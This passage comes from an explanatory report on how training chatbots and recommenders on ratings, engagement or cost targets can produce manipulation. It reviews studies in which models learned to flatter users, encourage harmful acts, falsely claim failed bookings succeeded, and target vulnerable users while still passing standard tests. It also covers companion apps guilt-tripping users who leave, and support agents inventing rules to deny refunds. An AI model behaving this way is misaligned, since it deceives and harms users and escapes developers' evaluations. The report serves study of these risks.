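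According to a reply in the thread, Facebook has at least experimented with deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. Its system therefore planned ahead to some extent, although it is unclear whether a short-sighted one would have worked as well. LinkedIn's notification system also plans ahead. Both systems could in principle gain from changing people's habits, but their existence is not evidence that they changed them.

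Most systems that rank posts and articles seem to look less far ahead. X's published score adds up predicted reactions to the post itself. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) notes that many standard recommendation methods, including ones used for news and music, assume that people's preferences never change. A system that assumes this cannot plan to change preferences, because its model leaves out the possibility that posts affect preferences and, through them, later clicks.

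The simulations also depend heavily on how their designers assume people change. In the political feed, posts from the other side push people away. In the toy news service, people grow more interested in whatever they see. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) draws on a model in which content can pull opinions toward it or push them away, and trains agents with rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Sparr says the work is not meant to prove that such tampering is happening or even possible with current methods. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users notice the drift and change what they click on, which can keep their opinions from drifting in the long run, but they may eventually stop clicking altogether.

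Whether a system counts as exploiting tampering also depends on which posts change the user. Suppose that favoured posts, not opposing ones, raise the user's click probability from 0.4 to 0.75. The feed then gives up no immediate clicks to change the user, and a system with γ = 0 will do it by showing what the user already likes. This system does not exploit tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, since it would recommend the same posts if people's tastes were fixed, but the user ends up just as polarised. Lankireddy and colleagues find a similar change in their mathematical model of a recommender designed for fixed tastes, where users are gradually drawn towards what it recommends. The more the recommender relies on what it has already learned instead of trying other content, the more it can polarise them. A short horizon removes the reward for changing users, but their preferences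 can still change as a side effect.

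## What happens when language models are trained on users' approval and continued use

Developers can train a chatbot on *ratings*, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, or on *retention*, meaning signs that people keep using it, such as another message or a visit the next day. Even an objective that counts a single rating can reward the chatbot for changing users' minds, because they read a reply before they rate it. Developers can also instruct a finished model to persuade people, without further training. Discussions of manipulative chatbots often confuse these methods. Testing a model with an instruction shows what it can do when asked, but researchers have to train a model on an objective to find out what it learns from that objective.

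### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. They then repeated a loop:

1. The current model talks to many simulated users with different backgrounds and requests.
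2. A second language model plays the users and rates the replies.
3. The researchers label the conversations with especially good ratings "thumbs up" and those with especially bad ratings "thumbs down".
4. A training method called KTO makes the first kind of reply more likely and the second kind less likely.
5. The updated model goes back to the first step, until the average rating stops rising.

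KTO suits this kind of data because it needs only a good or bad label for each reply, whereas many other methods need people to compare two replies to the same message. The model varies its replies at random, and training reinforces whichever variations get better ratings, so the model can learn to manipulate users without being instructed to.

The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

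| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after the user tried, for example, smoking | Play down the risks so that more users tried it |
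| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. The political setting changed least, because the original model already agreed with users a great deal.

All four settings involve *gameable feedback*, which a system can make positive by harming or misleading the person who gives it. In the booking setting, users can't see that the tool has failed, so they give a thumbs up when the system tells them their flight is booked. The developer sees satisfaction rise even though these users have no tickets. This is an example of *mimicry of the stated goal*, in which the measure of success improves because the system has misled or changed its users.

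The advice setting comes closest to user tampering. Its users start out undecided, and the model influences what they do next in a way that earns it better ratings later in the conversation. In the therapy setting, users already want to do the harmful thing, so the model only has to approve of it.

These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the harmful behaviour didn't depend on a long horizon. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm.

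### Why the model singled out 2% of users

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave gameable feedback. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. The gameable users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

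Suppose 2 users in 100 give a thumbs up only for encouragement, and the other 98 only for sensible advice.

| What the model does | Thumbs up per 100 users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2 |
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 98 |
| Encourages the 2 and advises the 98 | 100 |

The last option gains only two ratings, but it loses none from the other users. Training therefore favours it however small the vulnerable group is, provided that something distinguishes the groups and the vulnerable group appears often enough for the model to learn the difference. The model learned to target people even when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible, as long as some other detail distinguished the two groups.

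A model that could not tell users apart would do best by giving everyone sensible advice. This gives ratings from paid annotators one advantage over ratings from users. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but can't adapt to one person's weaknesses. Consumer chatbots often know a lot about their users, from the conversation itself or from a stored profile. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question made 14 models about 7 percentage points more likely to agree when they should have corrected the user. The experiment involved no training, so it did not test the effect of ratings, but it shows that models respond to this kind of information.

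Williams and colleagues then ran standard tests for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original.

The test questions came from general collections, so they rarely contained the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. A more realistic test could still miss the behaviour if it averaged results across all users. If a model encouraged drug use with every vulnerable user and with nobody else, a representative sample of therapy conversations would show a harm rate of 2%. An evaluator would have to compare groups of users in conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer has. Adding safety data to the training improved some test scores but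 did not remove the behaviour.

### Simulated users and small models

The experiment's main weakness is that no real people gave ratings. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users gameable, so the results don't show how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. They describe the advice setting in particular as unrealistic. The experiment does show how this kind of training affects a model if such users exist and the model can recognise them.

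Some evidence suggests that real people want uncritical support. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found ChatGPT's flattery irritating, but people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies, and some described becoming dependent on them. Reddit posts don't show how users would rate these replies, and comforting a lonely person is very different from encouraging self-destruction. Still, the posts make it plausible that a minority of users would reward agreement when it harms them.

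The models were also small. Llama-3-8B has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest model that Williams and colleagues tried, from Google's Gemma-2 family, had 27 billion, and it also became more harmful. Much larger models may have safety training that is harder to undo, but they may also be better at predicting what a user wants to hear. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models are more sycophantic for this reason. Larger models might therefore be no safer, although the survey's evidence comes from testing finished models, not from repeating the training loop.

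### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings and released it in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

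OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.92 to 0.82. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.85 to 0.80. The two replies tie at 40%. A developer can therefore make a model sycophantic by giving users' ratings more weight, without adding any reward for flattery as such.

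OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. The measures OpenAI uses in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But OpenAI had also trained the model to improve its thumbs ratings, so good ratings were weak evidence that the replies were better. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update based on the users' reactions.

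OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

This is the best public evidence that training on ratings can cause problems in a deployed product, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not publish a version trained without the ratings for comparison. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much. The account also doesn't describe any training on retention, and it lists patterns of use only among the measures for deciding whether to launch.

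### How much sycophancy comes from people's approval

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that a common explanation of sycophancy is too simple. According to this explanation, people prefer agreement, so training on their preferences produces models that agree.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta studied three datasets in which people had chosen between replies. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models on their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries. Much of this preference was reasonable, because it was often strongest when the user was right.

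The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. When people made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena votes are more like ratings inside a product, because ordinary users judge replies to their own messages. So the weak average preference for agreement shouldn't reassure a company that trains on its users' thumbs up.

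Training usually relies on a *reward model*, a model that learns to predict which replies people prefer and then scores new ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of these and found that all favoured agreement with the user to some extent, though the bias was much weaker in the four newer ones than in the oldest.

The other study, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), examined when sycophancy appears during training, using three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. The models first learned to predict text, then learned from example replies (supervised fine-tuning), and then from pairs of preferred and rejected replies (preference training). By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons,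 by an average of 4.2 points. On a test of social sycophancy, for example, OLMo 3's score rose from 52.9% to 83.9% by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and then to 87.9% with preference training.

Developers choose the example replies, so they may be responsible for much of the sycophancy that people blame on users' preferences. This doesn't contradict the results of Williams and colleagues, who repeatedly trained a model on its own users' reactions rather than on a prepared dataset of preferences. The models here were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the general tests used to measure sycophancy can miss behaviour aimed at a few people. Still, finding sycophancy in a finished model isn't enough to blame its training on ratings. Researchers would need to compare the model before and after that training.

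### Training on continued use

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's unusually detailed account of training chatbots for engagement. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta aimed to increase both breadth, which is the average share of the test period in which a user was active, and depth, which is the total use among people who were active at all.

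The researchers trained reward models to score individual replies, because they couldn't calculate how a small change in the language model would alter these measures and so couldn't train on them directly. The main reward model learned from the choices of trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Others predicted what users would do next, such as sending another message within ten minutes (a retention signal) or reacting with a thumbs up (a rating).

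Predictions of continuing and of a thumbs up both agreed fairly well with the main reward model in a small study. Even so, Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable for direct optimisation by reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- People often don't rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer, so the thumbs models favoured long answers over useful questions.
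- People tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The models therefore rewarded flattery, as had happened with ChatGPT.
- The share of positive reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and requests for images. A model could predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation without judging the reply.
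- The predictions depended too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply.

The first two problems concern ratings, while the other two could affect almost any prediction of users' behaviour. Using continued conversation as a training signal has a further weakness, because a reply that ends with a teasing question might score better than one that solves the user's problem and leaves them no reason to write again.

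Meta therefore used its predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs up only to help rank candidate replies. The top-ranked replies became examples for supervised fine-tuning. Retention still influenced training, but much less directly than if it had been the reward.

In seven-day tests after the public launch, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12, which barely changed breadth and reduced depth by 2.9%, even though a reward model rated its replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations. Version 12 had learned to score well with the reward model in ways that real users didn't like, and it used far too many emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% in these comparisons as a warning sign.

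Meta noticed this failure because engagement did not improve. A version that increased engagement by making people dependent would have counted as a success in the same test. The main measures that Nie and colleagues list for checking replies cover tone, formatting, refusals and obedience to instructions, but not dependence or whether people were glad they spent the extra time. None of this is evidence that Meta's characters manipulated anyone, but repeatedly keeping the most engaging version could reveal hidden incentives, as selection did in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues.

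### Chatbots that delay goodbyes

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six such apps responded when a user said goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the chatbot and then say it was leaving.

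In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Some replies made users feel guilty about leaving so soon, while others hinted at a secret or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used emotional manipulation.

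The researchers then tested whether such messages work. They recruited 1,178 adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The analysis covered the 1,161 who passed a comprehension check. The companion answered the goodbye with one of six fixed messages, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
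|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

The hint kept people in the conversation out of curiosity rather than enjoyment, and several of the other messages made people angry enough to reply. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, 75% of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. Under an engagement objective, all of this would count as extra use.

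Whether an objective favours such messages depends on the period over which it measures use. The hint adds about 82 seconds. If a typical user chats for 15 minutes a day, losing that user for a week removes 6,300 seconds, so over a week the hint increases total use unless it drives away at least 1 person in 77. Over 30 days, losing about 1 person in 330 is enough to cancel the gain. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit and to criticise the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. Measuring use over a longer period might therefore discourage pleas and threats but still favour milder messages that annoy fewer people.

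The study shows that the apps send these messages and that the messages prolong conversations, but not that training on retention produced them. A company could have written them into the chatbot's instructions, or the model could have learned them from romantic fiction. On some of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some characters might try to keep users from leaving because their creators described them as possessive. The contrast with Flourish is consistent with commercial incentives being the cause, but Flourish also differs from the other apps in its purpose and probably in its instructions. To identify the cause, a company would have to compare versions of one chatbot with and without training on retention.

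### Training to win sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. The model then learned to write more like the preferred message. In one version of the training, it also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of each message. The models were instructed to stay truthful.

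This is training on approval, but approval here means choosing between messages rather than rating how helpful a conversation was. The objective also doesn't depend on whether people come back.

Some of the gains and harms paired in the paper's abstract come from different training runs. The table below pairs gains and harms from the same runs, for the version that also learned from the audience's thoughts. An untrained model competing with itself would win 50% of the time. Deception means misrepresenting a product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other two.

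| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate of disinformation nearly tripled. This case also had the largest gain. In one post about a bombing, Qwen changed the death toll from 78 to 80. Populist language in election messages and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media also increased in both models.

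Most of the absolute changes are small, though. Qwen's 40% relative rise in sales deception amounts to about four more misleading pitches among 1,024 products. Llama gained more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation, so deception was not necessary for success.

It is also unclear how often deception caused the gains. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive although they hardly won more customers. The training may have made the pitches more enthusiastic in general, with false details as a side effect. If deception helped win customers, pitches with a false claim should win more often than similar pitches without one. El and Zou report that gains and harms usually rose together across their runs, which is some evidence that deception helped, but comparing matched pitches would be a better test.

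They checked one of the gains with real people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the result with simulated customers. The other two tasks had no such check, and language models may be poor substitutes for a real audience for those tasks. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu, and asked language models to write answers aimed at different levels of engagement. When asked for higher engagement, the models added evidence and step-by-step reasoning, whereas the answers that did best with real users had more emotion and more striking language. These models were prompted for engagement rather than trained on it, but the mismatch suggests that a simulated audience may reward different tactics from a real one. Training on real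 reactions could produce less false detail and more emotional pressure, or more of both.

### Testing a finished model

Outsiders can test how a model behaves even when they can't see how a company trained it. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how much people change. It reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

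Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with the model, while others read cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards, they all gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The model always had a hidden goal, but its instructions were to use manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive anyone in the other.

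To measure attempts at manipulation, the study used a second language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Since most users don't talk to a model with secret instructions to change their minds, the 8.8% figure is not a rate for ordinary use.

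The researchers compared changes in belief and behaviour among people who talked to the model with changes among people who read the cards. Despite the large difference in cues, the two versions of the model often had similar effects. On the topic of investments, both were more persuasive than the cards. In the health studies, people who talked to the version given only a hidden goal were less likely to strengthen their existing view than people who read the cards.

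Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade the participant. But they show that counting manipulative phrases doesn't measure their effects, and changes in belief don't show how often the model attempted manipulation, because people also change their minds when they hear a good argument.

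These findings all concern a model prompted to persuade. A developer could measure the effect of training on ratings or retention by running the same studies on a model before and after that training, without giving it a hidden goal either time. The developer would also need to recruit many more vulnerable people than a general sample contains. If 2% of the 10,101 participants had been vulnerable in the way Williams and colleagues simulated, that would have been about 200 people, or only seven or eight in each condition of each study.

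## How cost and speed targets can be met by discouraging users

Engagement objectives reward a chatbot for keeping people in a conversation. In customer service, the incentive usually runs the other way because each conversation costs the company money. The total cost is the number of requests times the average cost of each, so a system can lower it by:

- solving problems faster, which makes each request cheaper
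- preventing problems, for example by stating delivery dates clearly so that fewer people ask where their parcel is
- getting people to stop asking.

Only the last of these has to involve misleading people or wearing them down, but the accounts may not show the difference. If requests that cost $5 each fall from 1,000 to 800, the company saves $1,000 whether the other 200 people never had a problem or gave up on solving it.

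Which method a system uses depends on what it controls. A support bot usually controls only its replies. It can't repair a faulty billing system, and it can solve only some of the problems people bring to it. But in almost any chat it can ask another question, repeat an answer or say that nothing can be done, any of which may discourage the user. Discouraging requests saves money by reducing traffic, as deleting mail can cut the cost of an account, but it also turns away people who want something.

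### A bot scored on chats that never reach a human

Suppose a company scores its bot on the share of chats that never reach a human. If the bot solves 60 out of 100 chats, customers abandon 20, and the bot passes 20 to staff, it scores 80%, because abandoned chats count as much as solved ones.

Now suppose the bot asks several more questions before it offers a human agent, and half of the 20 customers who would have reached one give up instead. The score rises to 90%, although the bot solves no more problems than before.

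The company could instead count solved problems by asking all 100 customers a week later whether their problem has gone away. If staff solve 80% of the cases they receive, and nobody who gave up found another solution, the ranking of the two bots reverses.

| | Original bot | Bot that makes staff harder to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the bot | 60 | 60 |
| Abandoned | 20 | 30 |
| Passed to staff | 20 | 10 |
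| Never reached a human | 80% | 90% |
| Solved a week later | 76 | 68 |

The delay matters because a customer who is told that a refund is on its way can't yet know whether it will arrive. The company also has to ask people directly, since if it only counted repeat contacts, those who had given up would look satisfied.

Dividing the cost by the number of solved problems would not fix the objective. Srivastava's column on Indian consumer protection, *Trapped in the bot loop*, puts the cost of an AI interaction at around $0.50 and a human one at $6 or more. At those prices, the original bot's 100 chats cost $170, or $2.24 per solved problem, and the obstructive bot's cost $110, or $1.62. The obstructive bot still scores better because it leaves the expensive problems unsolved. The original bot solves eight more problems for an extra $60, so an objective would favour the original only if it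 valued each solved problem at more than $7.50.

Lost customers could also offset the savings. Each person who gives up saves the company $6 today. If 2% of them take their business elsewhere, and each of those customers would have brought in $300 of profit, the expected loss is also $6 per person who gives up. But a support department with a target for its own costs has no reason to count that loss.

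### Barriers that people designed

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reviewed bank chatbots in its 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance*. All ten of the largest US commercial banks used them, and the report cites an estimated saving of about $0.70 per interaction. Customers complained of "doom loops", in which a bot repeated unhelpful answers and offered no way to reach a person. One customer with a payment due that day got stuck in a loop with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee as a result.

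The CFPB attributes these loops mainly to the bots' limited abilities. Many used decision trees or keyword matching to choose responses that people had written in advance. It adds that using technology in place of staff "may also be an intentional choice" by companies that want to raise revenue or write off less debt, since automated systems may be less likely to waive fees. In either case, people's design and staffing decisions created the barrier, rather than a system that had learned to put customers off.

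Developers also decide how long a chatbot keeps trying before it transfers a user. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), which draws on interviews with the firm BlackBeltHelp, describes developers who use a cost-benefit analysis to choose which attempts the chatbot makes. The chatbot's time costs almost nothing, so it makes every attempt available to it.

Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the company counts the customer's time. Suppose an extra attempt takes two minutes and solves 5% of the remaining cases. For every 100 customers, the company avoids five human conversations, saving $30 in total, while the other 95 customers lose 190 minutes. If their time is worth more than about $9.50 an hour, they lose more than the company saves.

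Complaints about automated service have grown since the CFPB's report. The Better Business Bureau, which collects complaints about North American companies, received 22,351 complaints about AI and automation in 2023 and 33,809 in 2025, according to KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* (2026). The rise doesn't show that the average chatbot has become worse, because more companies now use chatbots and satisfied customers rarely file reports.

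A survey by the British charity Citizens Advice asked what happened to people who couldn't reach a human adviser at an essential service. Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot between you and a human?* reports that 44% had delays and 14% gave up. Under a cost target, that 14% could count as a saving. But the charity also describes barriers that people designed, such as online-only application forms and login checks that require a second device.

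However, *Consumers using AI to help manage their telecoms services*, by the telecoms regulator Ofcom, found limited evidence so far that AI is a systemic cause of problems for customers. It also found that companies were generally cautious about what they let AI do, and that some people were glad not to have to talk to anyone.

### What courts and regulators have decided

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot that gave a misleading answer, not one that kept a user from leaving. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal found against Air Canada after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. Srivastava recounts that the airline tried to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the company responsible for everything on its website. Nothing in this account suggests that Air Canada designed the error or that the chatbot learned it from a cost target.

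In October 2025, the Dutch consumer and data protection authorities warned that chatbots were increasingly trapping people in loops, and said existing law already requires companies to offer human contact. In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority said it would act against AI that steers consumers towards choices that benefit the company.

On 20 October 2026, New York City's consumer agency proposed a rule that would make it a deceptive practice to suggest that help is available and then repeatedly fail to provide it. According to Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules*, companies would have to provide an easy way to reach a person and could not blame the technology for unlawful conduct. An agency could enforce such a rule without finding out whether a manager or a training process had caused the failures.

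The city cited research from the consultancy Gartner, which found that chatbots resolve 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. A bot scored on keeping chats away from staff can therefore raise its score on most returns by resolving the request. On most billing disputes, it can raise its score only if the customer gives up, so the incentive to obstruct customers is stronger where they are more likely to need a human.

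### Lies that a model improvises under pressure

A company that uses a language model can obstruct customers without designing the obstruction in detail. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents in eight areas, including refunds, subscriptions and insurance claims. The researchers first asked each model, with no customer present, what the written policy entitled the customer to. They scored only the cases the model answered correctly, so ignorance could not explain a denial of the entitlement.

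The model read a private note, then talked to a simulated customer. In the refund cases, the note said the company was under heavy pressure to cut cash refunds. It told the model to avoid paying one "by any means available to you in the conversation", but did not mention lying.

On average, the models made false claims in about a quarter of the cases where the customer was in the right. The rate was zero for GPT-5.5 and about 53% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the note's only instruction was to follow the policy, no reported rate exceeded 2.1%. In most areas, the most common tactic was to invent a rule. For example, Llama-3.1-8B told a customer who was closing an account that the refund could be issued only as store credit.

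Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies to suspicious customers succeeded, compared with 58% of lies to trusting customers. In most areas, a lie counted as successful if the customer didn't notice it and didn't get what the company owed. The customers were language models, so these percentages may not hold for people.

In this experiment, a person wrote the words that put pressure on the model, and the model came up with the lie. The phrase "by any means" comes close to giving permission to lie, so a note that only mentioned a monthly refund target might produce fewer lies. The models also did not learn to lie from a cost target during the experiment.

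The same researchers tried to teach that lesson by training Llama-3.1-8B to reach the outcome the company preferred. Its rate of false claims stayed between 50% and 53%, compared with 51% before. This is only weak evidence that such training is harmless, because the model had reached that outcome in just 10% of its original attempts, which left few successes to learn from. The version that learned from live conversations also had only 50 training steps. Training one version to reach the outcome that customers were owed reduced the rate to 40%.

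A profit goal can have a similar effect. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business better than its rivals* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then didn't pay, reasoning that "every dollar matters". Nobody had designed that tactic, and the model had been given the goal but not trained on it.

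Without such pressure, models may transfer customers needlessly. In one test case in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), 17 of 20 models passed a simulated customer to a manager although the policy required them to close the case. A company may therefore have a legitimate reason to reduce transfers, but a target based only on the number of transfers doesn't distinguish needless transfers from necessary ones.

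### Speed, repeat contact and trained bots

Speed targets can also be met without helping customers any faster. If a customer needs 12 minutes of help and the bot ends the chat after four, the customer may have to start two more. The average chat then takes four minutes instead of 12, although the customer has spent just as long. To detect this, a company has to count how often people return with the same problem.

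*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 service workers to supervise an AI system that handled standard requests. Across all 680,676 chats in the study, 43% of customers came back about the same issue within seven days.

Chats that the AI was eligible to handle became 16.8% shorter, and the return rate did not change significantly. If each chat has the same 43% chance of leading to another, the return rate would have to rise to about 53% to cancel the time saved. So the AI probably did not save time by cutting people off. Customers still rated these chats 0.41 points lower out of five.

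The exception was a small group of chats, 8.6% of those the AI handled, in which an algorithm called in a worker only after detecting frustration or doubt. Compared with similar chats that a human handled throughout, these took 41% longer, had a return rate 6 percentage points higher and were rated almost a point lower. People had designed the rule for when to call in a worker, and in these cases it acted too late. Wang and colleagues don't report any sign that the AI had learned to delay the transfer.

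Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, describe a bot that did learn by reinforcement. It answers questions about a company's referral programme, and the company, T-Tech, wanted to increase the share of chats that close without a human. But the researchers did not use that share as the reward. For an answer in words, the core of the reward was

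p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

where p is the share of the bot's factual claims that the records it looked up support, and c is roughly the share of verified facts from a human operator's reply that it includes. Other terms penalised the bot for breaking service rules or missing what the customer needed. Under this reward, a reply that stalls earns little even if the customer gives up.

The share of closed chats still affected which version T-Tech deployed, and choosing a version this way can favour behaviour that the reward does not. In a nine-day trial, the chosen version closed 84.4% of chats, while a version trained to imitate a stronger model closed 82.2%. In an earlier test on hard cases, the chosen version had addressed the customer's need 71.5% of the time and the other version 80.4%. An obstructive bot would also close more chats while meeting fewer needs. But that test judged only a single reply,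 and expert reviewers of the live chats found critical errors in 0.9% of the chosen version's conversations and 3.1% of the other's.

The larger test that followed is reassuring. The new bot closed 80.8% of chats without a human, compared with 63.3% for the company's older scripted bot, and repeat contact within 48 hours was lower (28.9% versus 34.1%). If the bot had closed the extra chats by frustrating people, some would have tried again and repeat contact would probably have risen. However, the test lasted only eight days and could not count people who permanently gave up on a small bonus.

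### The thin evidence for learned obstruction

A customer service bot could learn to obstruct customers without anyone intending it. For example, its reward might be 1 for each chat that ends without a transfer to a human and 0 otherwise, while its replies vary at random during training. In some chats it asks for an order number that the customer has already given, and the share of customers who leave before reaching a human is 5 percentage points higher in those chats. Asking again then earns 0.05 more reward on average, so training makes the question more common, even if the bot has no concept of patience or fatigue.

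None of the complaints, rulings or experiments described here documents a deployed system that learned to discourage users because it was given a cost or speed target. The closest example is the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to talk users out of booking, but it learned from simulated ratings and never served real customers.

A bot that had learned to obstruct customers would also be hard to detect. Companies seldom publish what they reward their bots for, and a customer stuck in a loop can't tell whether the cause is a manager's decision, a weak bot or the way the bot was trained. If the company counts abandoned chats as closed, its own records will show an improvement.

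## How to decide whether an observed change in users is manipulation

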